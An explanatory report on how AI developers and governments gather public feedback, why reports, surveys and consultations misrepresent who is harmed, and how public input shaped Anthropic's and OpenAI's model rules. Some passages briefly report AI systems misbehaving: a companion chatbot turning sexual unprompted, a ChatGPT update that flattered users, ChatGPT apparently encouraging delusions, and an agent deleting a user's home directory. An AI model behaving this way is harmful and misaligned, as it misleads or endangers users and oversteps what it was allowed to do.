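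People on low incomes have the most to lose from a wrong decision about welfare benefits. They were also more likely than richer people to think that their concerns about AI outweighed its benefits, even after the institutes allowed for age, education and digital skills. Surveys can reach this group, and the institutes recruited extra people on low incomes and with few digital skills. But asking people about their concerns gathers opinions, and someone would have to ask what happened to them to learn about their experiences.

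Half of those surveyed felt that decisions about AI didn't represent their views and values, while 27% felt they did. Older people were more likely to feel unrepresented. These feelings are only indirect evidence that the public goes unheard, since someone can feel ignored by an official who read their letter carefully.

Official consultations don't fill the gap, because they usually attract few people and most respondents don't describe their own experiences. *The need for trust*, by the AI company Imbue, analysed about 1,200 comments that individuals sent to a US government agency about holding AI systems accountable. Only 9% of the comments described a harm to the commenter, while two-thirds described a harm to a group.

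### Complaints that met silence or blame

Other people do report what happened to them, but without result. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. Some had problems that a developer would presumably want to know about. One user's companion on the app Nomi.AI became sexual unprompted, and nothing the user tried stopped it. Filters interrupted another user's harmless conversations about female sexual health.

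A few described trying to complain. The Nomi.AI user said that the company deleted critical posts, and that when people raised problems on its forums, the lead developer suggested they must have said something to cause the problems. A Replika user got "a wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested the user had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. Someone who filed a formal disability complaint against OpenAI had heard nothing after more than a month.

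These accounts come from a small group of volunteers recruited through Reddit communities about AI companions. Eom and colleagues chose not to verify them, and the companies might describe the same events differently. A moderator who suspects that a user provoked the chatbot will sometimes be right. The interviews show that complaints can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often this happens.

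These cases also show more than one kind of failure. The Replika moderator and the Nomi.AI developer evidently read the users' complaints, but the companies rejected them. In the OpenAI case, there was no reply, so we can't tell whether anyone read the complaint.

Shame probably stops other users from complaining. One interviewee posted a screenshot of a conversation with an AI companion and deleted it within two hours because of harassment. The interviewee had also received death threats. A private reporting channel is more valuable to people with such strong reasons to keep quiet in public. Switching to a competitor is also harder for someone attached to a particular companion than for someone who uses a chatbot to write emails.

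### How much listening already goes on

But there is much evidence that companies and researchers do ask people about AI. The main chatbots have buttons for rating answers, and polls also reach the half of American adults who don't use chatbots. Dreksler, Law and colleagues summarize research on public attitudes in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, and four of them helped build a database for such surveys. According to Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, growing calls to engage the public have led to more surveys.

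Anthropic's interviews collect much more than a poll does. The company built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people, to learn what Clio can't show, such as how people feel about Claude's answers. In a test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic said one aim was to use people's feedback to develop better products, and it released the transcripts so other researchers could study them.

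Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The company had invited everyone with a Claude account to take part. Claude asked each person a set list of questions and chose follow-up questions based on the answers. It then sorted the interviews by topic and picked out quotations, and a small team of researchers analysed the results. Reading every interview would have taken one person years, even at five minutes each.

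Many of the interviewees described things that had happened to them, so such experiences are being collected. For example, 37% said that AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of those had seen this for themselves. Educators were at least 2.5 times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen AI weaken people's ability to think, presumably among their students.

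The study is limited to people who used Claude, and Pew found in February 2026 that only 6% of American adults did. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that asking about their hopes first may have made their answers more positive.

Anthropic is vague about what it did with the results and doesn't name any change to Claude that came from the interviews. It says the results inform how it builds Claude, "reinforced the importance of work we're already doing" and suggested new questions. Its plans are mostly for more research, including a study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time. Anthropic also says, on a page about the interview programme, that it shares what it learns with policymakers and independent researchers.

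In the acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, for feedback and direction, so the findings reached at least one senior person. Outsiders usually learn less than this about who reads a company's research on its users, but they still can't tell whether anyone responsible for training Claude acted on the findings.

The company has also surveyed people who don't use AI, as part of an online survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 that it plans to repeat regularly (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the answers were awkward for Anthropic. Only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Among people who never used AI, 70% were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it every day at work, so a company that interviewed only its users would have underestimated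 this worry.

Anthropic published these results alongside a description of its policy proposals, which it calls "relevant to these findings". The proposals include mandatory independent safety tests and a government power to block or recall dangerous systems. Anthropic doesn't claim that the survey led to them. Respondents' most popular choice for making AI benefit humanity was holding AI companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three. Anthropic's description doesn't mention liability.

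### Who goes unheard

Developers have chatbot users' ratings and conversations and, in Anthropic's case, tens of thousands of interviews, so it is wrong to say that nobody collects the experiences of these users as a group. Individual users may still get no reply, and some companion-app users say that companies blamed them for the problems they reported. In both cases, the more plausible complaint is that companies receive the feedback but don't act on it, or don't tell anyone if they do.

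Inaction is also the best-supported complaint about how the public's opinions are treated. Pew has asked Americans how they feel about AI every year since 2021. In three of the last four years, more than half said they were more concerned than excited, and in the other year exactly half did. Politicians and executives who follow the subject must know this, though they may have good reasons to disagree with the public.

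It is much harder to tell how often feedback gets lost between the people who collect it and the people in charge, because this happens inside organisations. The interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest that some feedback does get lost, but they were few and are now about four years old.

The experiences most likely to go uncollected are those of people assessed by an AI system without their knowledge, such as benefit claimants, loan applicants and families given a risk score. They have no conversation with the system that could be analysed and no feedback button to press. Polls ask for their opinions of AI in general but seldom ask what a particular system did to them.

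People assessed by a welfare agency should be among the easiest to ask, since the agency has their names and addresses. It could tell them that it uses AI and explain how to challenge the result. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65% of people said a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology. If the agency analysed the appeals together, it would also have a record of where its system goes wrong.

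## Does collected feedback represent the public?

Feedback needs to represent the public for some uses but not others. One accurate report is enough to show that a chatbot can suggest a dangerous dose, even if the person who sent it is unlike most users. But companies and officials also use feedback to judge how common a problem is, whom it affects most and what people want done about it. For these purposes it matters who responded, because people who choose to respond often differ from those who don't, a problem researchers call self-selection bias.

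### How true reports can mislead

Even if every report is true, the reports together can point to the wrong group. The number of reports to expect from a group is:

expected reports = users × harm rate × chance that a harmed person reports

The table applies this to two invented groups who use the same product.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm rate | 1% | 3% |
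| Harmed users | 1,000 | 600 |
| Chance that a harmed user reports | 5% | 1% |
| Reports | 50 | 6 |
| Reports per 10,000 users | 5 | 3 |

Suppose a product harms members of Group B three times as often as members of Group A, but Group A sends more than eight times as many reports. Comparing reports per user accounts for A's larger size, but A still appears to be harmed more, by 5 to 3, because its members are more willing to report. The reports alone can't correct for this difference because they contain no information about people who were harmed and didn't report it.

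Small gaps in reporting can build up into large ones. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five stages between a harm and an entry in a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, record it and get the record to someone who reports it, and then the database has to pick up the report. Biases at these stages multiply. If 50% of harms to city residents and 40% of harms to villagers get through each stage, about 3.1% of the harms to city residents and 1.0% of the harms to villagers reach the database.

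The framework gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody affected can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Children are another group whose experiences reach the databases second-hand. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 child-related AI incidents from three public databases. Every account came through someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator. The databases are also more likely to include sudden, alarming events than gradual harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, which may never involve a single reportable event.

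### Finding harmed groups from reports

Reports can still reveal that a system harms one group more than others, if the analyst is willing to assume something about who reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, set out the method behind the loan example described earlier. It expresses the comparison of shares as a ratio:

over-representation = group's share of reports ÷ group's share of the affected population

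The analyst wants to know something else, which is the group's relative risk, meaning its harm rate divided by the average harm rate. To get from one to the other, the analyst assumes a limit, *b*, on how many more reports the group files for each case of harm than the population as a whole. Then:

relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ *b*

In the paper's example, a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and no group is more than 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm. The group's harm rate must then be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

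The analyst doesn't need to know exactly how readily each group reports, which is a big advantage because usually nobody knows. But the limit guards only against mistaking a group that reports more readily for one that is harmed more. In the invented example, Group B makes up 16.7% of users and 10.7% of reports, so its over-representation is about 0.64. The test wouldn't flag Group B even though its true relative risk is 2.25, and more reports in the same proportions wouldn't change that result.

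Some people also report problems that didn't happen, or that had another cause. The paper's second formula allows for this when estimating a group's actual harm rate, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.5, and its harmed members report at twice the average rate for the whole population. If its unharmed members report at the average rate, the group's harm rate is at least 50%. If they report at 1.4 times the average rate, the minimum falls to about 17%.

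Testing many groups at once makes a false alarm more likely, so the method divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the groups. With 29 groups and an overall risk of 10%, the permitted risk for each group's test is about 0.34%. If two groups are harmed equally, the test tends to detect the harm to the larger one first, so harm to small minorities tends to be detected later.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They assumed that no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. The version of the test they found most practical flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

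They also used records of 183,000 mortgage applicants at three of the largest US lenders. Journalists had previously found that the mortgage industry rejected some racial groups more often, even when applicants had healthy levels of debt. Nobody had collected reports from the applicants, so the team simulated the reports. In one simulation, the applicants in the best financial health were the most likely to report a rejection, and in another they were the least likely.

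The test worked in both cases when the team set it to look for an over-representation of 1.2. It first flagged a group after an average of 638 and 403 reports respectively, and the flagged groups actually had about 1.7 times the average rate of rejections despite healthy debt levels. At a stricter setting of 1.8, it needed 16,425 and 4,629 reports. A faster version was less reliable. At a setting of 1.6, with the least healthy applicants reporting most, the groups it flagged first had an average true relative risk of only 1.05.

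In these simulations, whether applicants reported depended on their finances. The simulations didn't include groups that stay silent because they distrust the bank or can't read the form, which is where the method is most likely to fail.

### Estimating who stays silent

Cities have a similar problem with residents' complaints about fallen trees and broken streetlights. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a way to estimate how readily each neighbourhood reports such incidents, using duplicate reports. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, so it can use the speed of further reports to estimate how readily people in that area report. If further reports come slowly, the area probably has other fallen trees that nobody has reported. The researchers applied this method to over 100,000 reports in New York and over 900,000 in Chicago, and found large socioeconomic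 differences in how quickly people reported similar incidents.

Duplicate reports would help with an AI fault that many people experience at once, such as a bad update to a chatbot. They would help much less with a rejected loan or a wrong risk score, because only the one person affected can report each case.

Another approach is to compare reports with an independent check. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines New Yorkers' reports with ratings by government inspectors. Places with worse ratings were more likely to generate reports, so the reports were informative. But for four types of incident, a model trained only on reports barely predicted the inspectors' ratings, with correlations of 0.1 or less. The AI equivalent of an inspector would be someone examining a random selection of a bank's loan decisions, including those nobody complained about.

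### What feedback buttons collect

The way an organisation collects feedback also affects what people tell it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about its feedback features. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, or ask for a new answer and say whether it was better. Of those surveyed, 76% had used the thumbs and 63% had compared a new answer with the old one, but only 29% had written a comment.

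Even the people who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product's performance. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the reasons listed in the survey. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface encourages this. Users judge one answer at a time, so someone who objects to their employer replacing a colleague with ChatGPT has no particular answer to mark down. Users also can't discuss a problem with one another or revise their feedback later.

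That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it because everyone used the same interface. Perhaps most users had more trouble with wrong answers than with ethical problems. OpenAI also asked for feedback about harm, and the comment window included a box for marking an answer as harmful. Researchers could test the explanation better by giving similar users different feedback forms and comparing what they write.

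Only people who use ChatGPT can rate its answers, so the interface excludes everyone else. The 78 survey respondents who had given no feedback through the interface most often said they hadn't known they could. The survey's sample was also far from typical. Over three-quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and the researchers recruited some of them on forums for AI enthusiasts.

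### What survey answers depend on

A survey can reach people who would never click a feedback button, but its results depend on the questions, the sample and how someone summarises the answers. Dreksler and colleagues give an example from an official British survey in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits. A company could report that only 28% were pessimistic, while a campaigner could report that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, because only 14% thought the benefits were greater. Both statements are true, but they leave out the largest group, the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were about equal.

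The best samples give every member of the population a known chance of selection. According to Dreksler and colleagues, only 18% of the AI opinion surveys they examined used such a sample. The other 82% recruited people online, 39% with quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population and 43% without. These figures cover surveys from 2014 to 2023, so current practice may be better.

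Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI and found that 14 claimed a representative sample but did not use the term consistently. In 38 of the 44, participants gave no feedback on the survey's design, so the researchers could easily have left out the questions that mattered most to participants.

A sample can also match the population overall and still be wrong about a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite one British health survey that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another that put it at 6%. The surveys agreed much more closely about the white majority. An AI survey with 1,000 respondents may include only a few people from a small ethnic group, and its overall margin of error doesn't show how imprecise the results for that group are.

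### Complaints on social media

Social media lets people describe problems that no survey thought to ask about, but the problems that spread get the most attention. Dai and colleagues compare two complaints about ChatGPT from spring 2025. Users filled Twitter with examples of flattery from an update that OpenAI then withdrew, and likes and reposts showed how many people agreed. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged "spiritual delusions". National magazines covered these accounts, but by June OpenAI had published no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suspect that Reddit threads and magazine features made the crises look like separate personal stories. They also acknowledge that OpenAI could end the flattery simply by restoring the previous version, while the delusions were probably harder to fix.

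Researchers can reduce the effect of popularity by reading everything, including posts that nobody shared. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026), by a team mostly from Google, describes a system that does this with an AI model. The team began with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, summarised each one, and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories that it drew up from the posts.

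The results include problems that expert-written lists tend to miss or cover only in general terms. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms. Office workers described managers who ordered them to use AI and left them to correct its mistakes. One user's AI agent deleted their home directory. The system can also pick up a new problem within days, well before most researchers could organise a survey.

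The Reddit numbers are a poor guide to how common each harm is. The team chose the 1,000 communities because an unusually high share of their posts concerned AI harms. Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more likely to be male and American than the general public. When the team checked a sample, about 30% of the posts that the model had counted as harms didn't qualify, so the total of 575,000 is probably too high. User frustration, much of it routine complaints about the product, was the largest category, at 45% of posts.

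Reddit posts also skew towards harm to the person writing. Over 70% of the posts concerned such harm, and broader problems such as the concentration of power were too rare to get their own category. People may care about these broader problems without posting about them, since it is much easier to describe a chatbot's mistake than to trace a change in society to a particular AI system.

Rowe and colleagues found that some complaints rose suddenly after companies changed their products. Posts grieving for a lost AI companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. These posts numbered about 8,500, or 1.5% of the total, and more than half came from three communities. A company that ranked complaints by volume would put them near the bottom, although some people who wrote them described something close to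 bereavement.

### When an average hides a minority

Averages have the same weakness as rankings by volume. Suppose a company makes its chatbot more businesslike and asks 100 users to rate the change from −10 to +10. Ninety slightly prefer the new version and give it +1. The other ten had relied on the chatbot for companionship and give it −8. The average is (90 × 1 − 10 × 8) ÷ 100, or +0.1, so the change looks harmless. The average would also be +0.1 if ten users had given +1 and the rest had given 0, even though nobody would have been worse off.

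A thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote would hide even more, because the result would be 90 to 10 in favour without showing how strongly the ten objected. The company could avoid both mistakes by looking at the full spread of ratings and checking which users gave the lowest ones. It would still have to decide whether a small gain for ninety people justified a large loss for ten, because no method of counting can settle that.

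Giving extra weight to strong feelings encourages people to exaggerate. Anyone who knows that a −10 counts for more than a −3 has a reason to choose −10. Discussion may work better, since people have to explain why something matters to them, but few have time to discuss every decision that affects them.

### AI agents that speak for people

Google DeepMind has tested whether AI agents could take part in such discussions on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) describes a process in which an agent interviews someone about a policy and then represents them in a group discussion with other people's agents. A separate AI model drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

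The team first used simulated people to run 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents. The agents in these discussions agreed at the first opportunity every time, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. Real people would probably have argued more. The team therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

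The main experiment consisted of 5,947 of these budget discussions, again with simulated people. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its person had wanted. To calculate the score, they added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would add up to 40 and the score would be 80.

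Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative gained influence, as did agents that asked for specific numbers or spoke later in each round. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the rest, and agents running on Mistral Large had less.

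Because the researchers assigned these features at random, the differences can't be due to some simulated people having more popular views. The results suggest a person could gain influence over a policy by choosing a better model or telling their agent to be stubborn. People who know how to instruct AI well would then be over-represented, even if everyone had exactly one agent.

The team also recruited 746 people, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and had each try three processes. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent to one, and gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy. Most preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for using an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated using an agent about as fair as taking part directly.

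The other members of the direct discussion were AI agents, so the study didn't compare an AI representative with a meeting of real people. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine choosing between the two. People who already used AI a lot and viewed it positively were more satisfied with all three processes, which suggests that an optional scheme would attract them first. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system, and one complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

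Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also represent the public in discussions of confidential company information. That would address one of the main obstacles to public involvement in AI safety, but they haven't tested it. The people represented would struggle to check whether their agents had argued well, because they couldn't see the evidence.

### Organised campaigns and AI-written comments

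Official consultations are open to anyone, so a well-organised campaign can easily supply most of the responses. People who sign a form letter may sincerely agree with it, and a campaign does nothing improper by encouraging them. But officials who receive 10,000 copies of a letter learn how many people the campaign could mobilise, not how many people in the country agree.

In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) explain that US law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments in public comments, not the number of comments, so agencies don't have to treat a consultation as a vote. Both used to read public comments as federal officials, and they warn that a high total can hide how few comments contain information that would help improve a rule.

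Researchers often discard short comments for the same reason. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that commenters put before US regulators, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about 80% of these, and most of the others were form letters. This was sensible for a study of citations, but an agency that did the same would miss a claimant who explained in three sentences how a computer had stopped their benefits.

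The reported number of comments may also be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's consultation website could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on one consultation, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed change to the rules for federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question asking how many people a comment represents.

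Some comments don't come from the people whose names are on them, or from any real person. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that officials in several American communities have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy.

AI makes it much easier to write a convincing comment, whether real or fake. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists public comments, complaint letters and remarks for planning meetings among 50 examples in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*. A long, specific letter used to be decent evidence that someone cared enough to spend an evening on it, but now it may have taken only a few seconds to write.

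British organisations are already struggling with the volume of AI-assisted messages. *Kommersant* (2026), a Russian newspaper summarising a report in *The Guardian*, quotes a senior caseworker at the Labour Party who estimates that AI has played some part in half the emails the party receives. Researchers have started to call this "agentic flooding". Staff need time to read and answer each message, so a flood can delay help for everyone.

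Discarding these messages would be a mistake, though, because someone who writes poor English or finds official forms intimidating may use a chatbot to describe a real problem they might not otherwise have reported. In the invented example, a tool that raised Group B's chance of reporting from 1% to 5% would increase that group's reports from 6 to 30 and reveal its higher rate of harm. The same tool could make the reports less representative if mainly Group A used it.

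### Samples, weights and checks

The most reliable remedy is to choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to come forward. If the company in the invented example asked 2,000 randomly chosen users from each group, and they all answered, it would expect to find 20 harmed people in Group A and 60 in Group B, a difference that was missing from the reports. A campaign couldn't easily distort the result, since sending more messages wouldn't get its supporters into the sample.

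Random samples are bad at finding rare problems. If a fault harms one user in 100,000, a survey of 2,000 will almost certainly miss it. A reporting system open to a million users would give about ten harmed people the chance to describe it. Reports are therefore better suited to discovering problems, and samples to estimating how common they are. Neither will reveal a harm that people haven't noticed, such as a biased credit score, so someone also has to examine the system's decisions directly.

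Weighting can correct some imbalances after collection. If men make up half of a product's users but 80% of respondents, an analyst can count each man's answer as 0.625 of a response and each woman's as 2.5. This works if the women who answered resemble the women who didn't. Tahaei and colleagues warn that they may not, because discriminatory questions can intimidate members of some marginalised groups and put them off taking part. Weighting the remaining responses more heavily won't recover the missing views.

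Analysts can adjust reports in a similar way, by dividing each group's number of reports by its chance of reporting. For Group B, 6 ÷ 0.01 gives the correct 600 harmed users. But if analysts wrongly assumed a 3% chance, their estimate would fall to 200, or 1% of the group, and B would seem no worse off than A.

Verification can catch false reports, but it can't find the people who never reported. Dai and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a reporting system could check a subset of the reports to estimate what share are accurate, without investigating them all. Similarly, the people running a consultation can contact a random selection of commenters to confirm that they exist and sent the comment. Checking everyone's identity would catch more fakes, but it would deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as the AI-companion user who received death threats.

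Finally, organisations should publish enough about their methods for outsiders to spot the remaining problems. Survey organisers should publish the exact questions, all the answers, how they found participants and how many people declined. Those running a consultation should report how many separate people commented, how many form letters arrived and how officials or their software grouped the comments. Rowe and colleagues publish the instructions they gave their AI model, so another team can change the wording and see whether the same complaints rank highest.

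## Has public input changed what AI companies do?

Public input has changed several decisions at AI companies, most clearly two at OpenAI in 2025. In April the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that users found too flattering, and in August it restored a model it had removed days earlier. OpenAI's formal survey of public opinion, published the same month, had a smaller effect. The test for each case is whether the public changed the decision, whether that mattered and whether the change lasted.

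Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which benefit from appearing to listen. OpenAI's admission that user ratings helped make ChatGPT worse is therefore easier to believe than its statements that feedback made later models better.

### Two experiments in 2023

Anthropic trains Claude partly by having a model judge answers against a set of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what those principles should be. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals, and the team turned the statements with broad support into a second constitution. About half of its ideas matched Anthropic's. The rest focused more on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

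Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it wrote in the documentation that it had added a principle, taken from this experiment, that encourages respect for disability rights. This is good evidence of influence because Anthropic named both the rule and its source and had no obvious commercial reason to add it. But it was only one principle in a long list. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains its reasoning, which makes it hard to tell how much of the addition remains.

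Also in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise on AI risks with OpenAI. About 1,000 Americans repeatedly chose the more important of two statements about making AI safe for the public, and their choices produced a ranking of concerns. The ranking's effect is much harder to trace because it doesn't correspond to any one rule or release. If OpenAI later tested for a risk near the top, it may have planned to do so already. The exercise would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had recorded beforehand which tests it would add or drop in response.

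### The Model Spec survey

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the company was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes the outcome of this work. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own languages.

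Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. They also rated short criteria for a good answer, such as whether a reply about universal basic income should give the arguments on both sides, and could write their own.

OpenAI then gave the same prompts and answers to an AI model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, and told it to rank the answers using the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

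The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, as a later OpenAI study of the same participants does, random guessing would score 50%. The ranker had also been trained on human preference data before it was given the Model Spec, so its rankings might have matched people's even where the document gave little guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. Running the same model without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement the document accounts for.

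OpenAI also chose the prompts. Participants could disagree with the company about how to answer a question on politics, but they couldn't raise a subject the prompts didn't cover.

### From rankings to new wording

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and tested which drafts brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each one. A researcher couldn't read explanations from a million people, but this one noticed things the automated process missed. In one conversation, for example, they inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

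OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. They also considered risks that participants could not see, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow manipulation on a huge scale.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, reproduces one change OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic, politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid manipulating people or groups by exploiting their characteristics. Someone could have read the old rule as excluding a speech for a named candidate, but the new wording clearly permits one if it is meant for a general audience.

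OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its intentions, but that it needed to do more research and product work before it could offer this responsibly.

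There is a good argument for the first refusal. Participants saw one answer to one user at a time, and a person who likes a campaign message written for pensioners may not want every campaign to be able to tailor a message to each voter. OpenAI similarly argues that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance.

But OpenAI could have explained these risks to the participants and asked again. It never showed them the final proposals, including the ones it adopted, and it concedes that it may have misread their views. Finding the participants again wouldn't have been difficult, since 685 of them came back for a later OpenAI study.

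The exercise probably changed what OpenAI decided. The new wording deals with a subject on which participants disagreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI credits them for the changes it adopted. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, because the reviewers were also considering work already in progress.

The exercise does worse on the importance of the changes it produced. OpenAI distinguishes requests for clarification, which its principles already support, from requests to change a principle, and says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stands in its hierarchy. The public therefore had most influence over the wording of rules that OpenAI already believed in.

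OpenAI later claimed more broadly, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that many changes to the Model Spec since its first version came from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and organised exercises. It didn't identify any of these changes. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments give final approval. Outsiders can compare the published versions to see what changed, but they would need a note beside each change to know whose feedback led to it.

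### What happened to the erotica proposal

In October 2025, two months after publishing the survey, OpenAI announced that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. When critics objected, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The announcement seemed to give the survey's participants what they wanted, but it is weak evidence that they influenced OpenAI, which had intended to move in this direction before it asked them.

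*OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026), drawing on *Financial Times* reporting, describes how OpenAI planned the feature for December 2025, delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced descriptions of illegal acts. OpenAI's advisers warned about unhealthy emotional attachment. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with little upside.

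OpenAI also had trouble keeping children out of ChatGPT's planned adult-content option. Its system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. If that rate held for minors, the system would treat about 100,000 of every million under-18 users as adults. In September 2026 the option still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article.

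Shelving the feature may well have been right, and participants might have agreed if they had known about the 10% error rate. Even so, objections from staff, advisers and investors carried more weight than support from the chief executive and a large share of the participants.

### Turning the survey into a test

In January 2026, OpenAI also used the survey to develop a way of scoring models. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) based the scoring on the criteria that participants had rated and written. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (a model should avoid this) to +10 (a model should do this).

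In the full version of the test, the weight of a criterion is:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but with sharply diminishing returns. For example, a criterion with an average rating of +6 from 16 people has a weight of 6 × 2, or 12. If only one person had rated it, the weight would be 6. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total an answer could achieve.

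This formula puts criteria that participants wrote themselves at a disadvantage. OpenAI didn't show them to anyone else, so each has only one rater and can't weigh more than 10. A criterion that OpenAI supplied could easily weigh more, because many people rated it.

A shorter version has up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. It is easier to use but omits much of the disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

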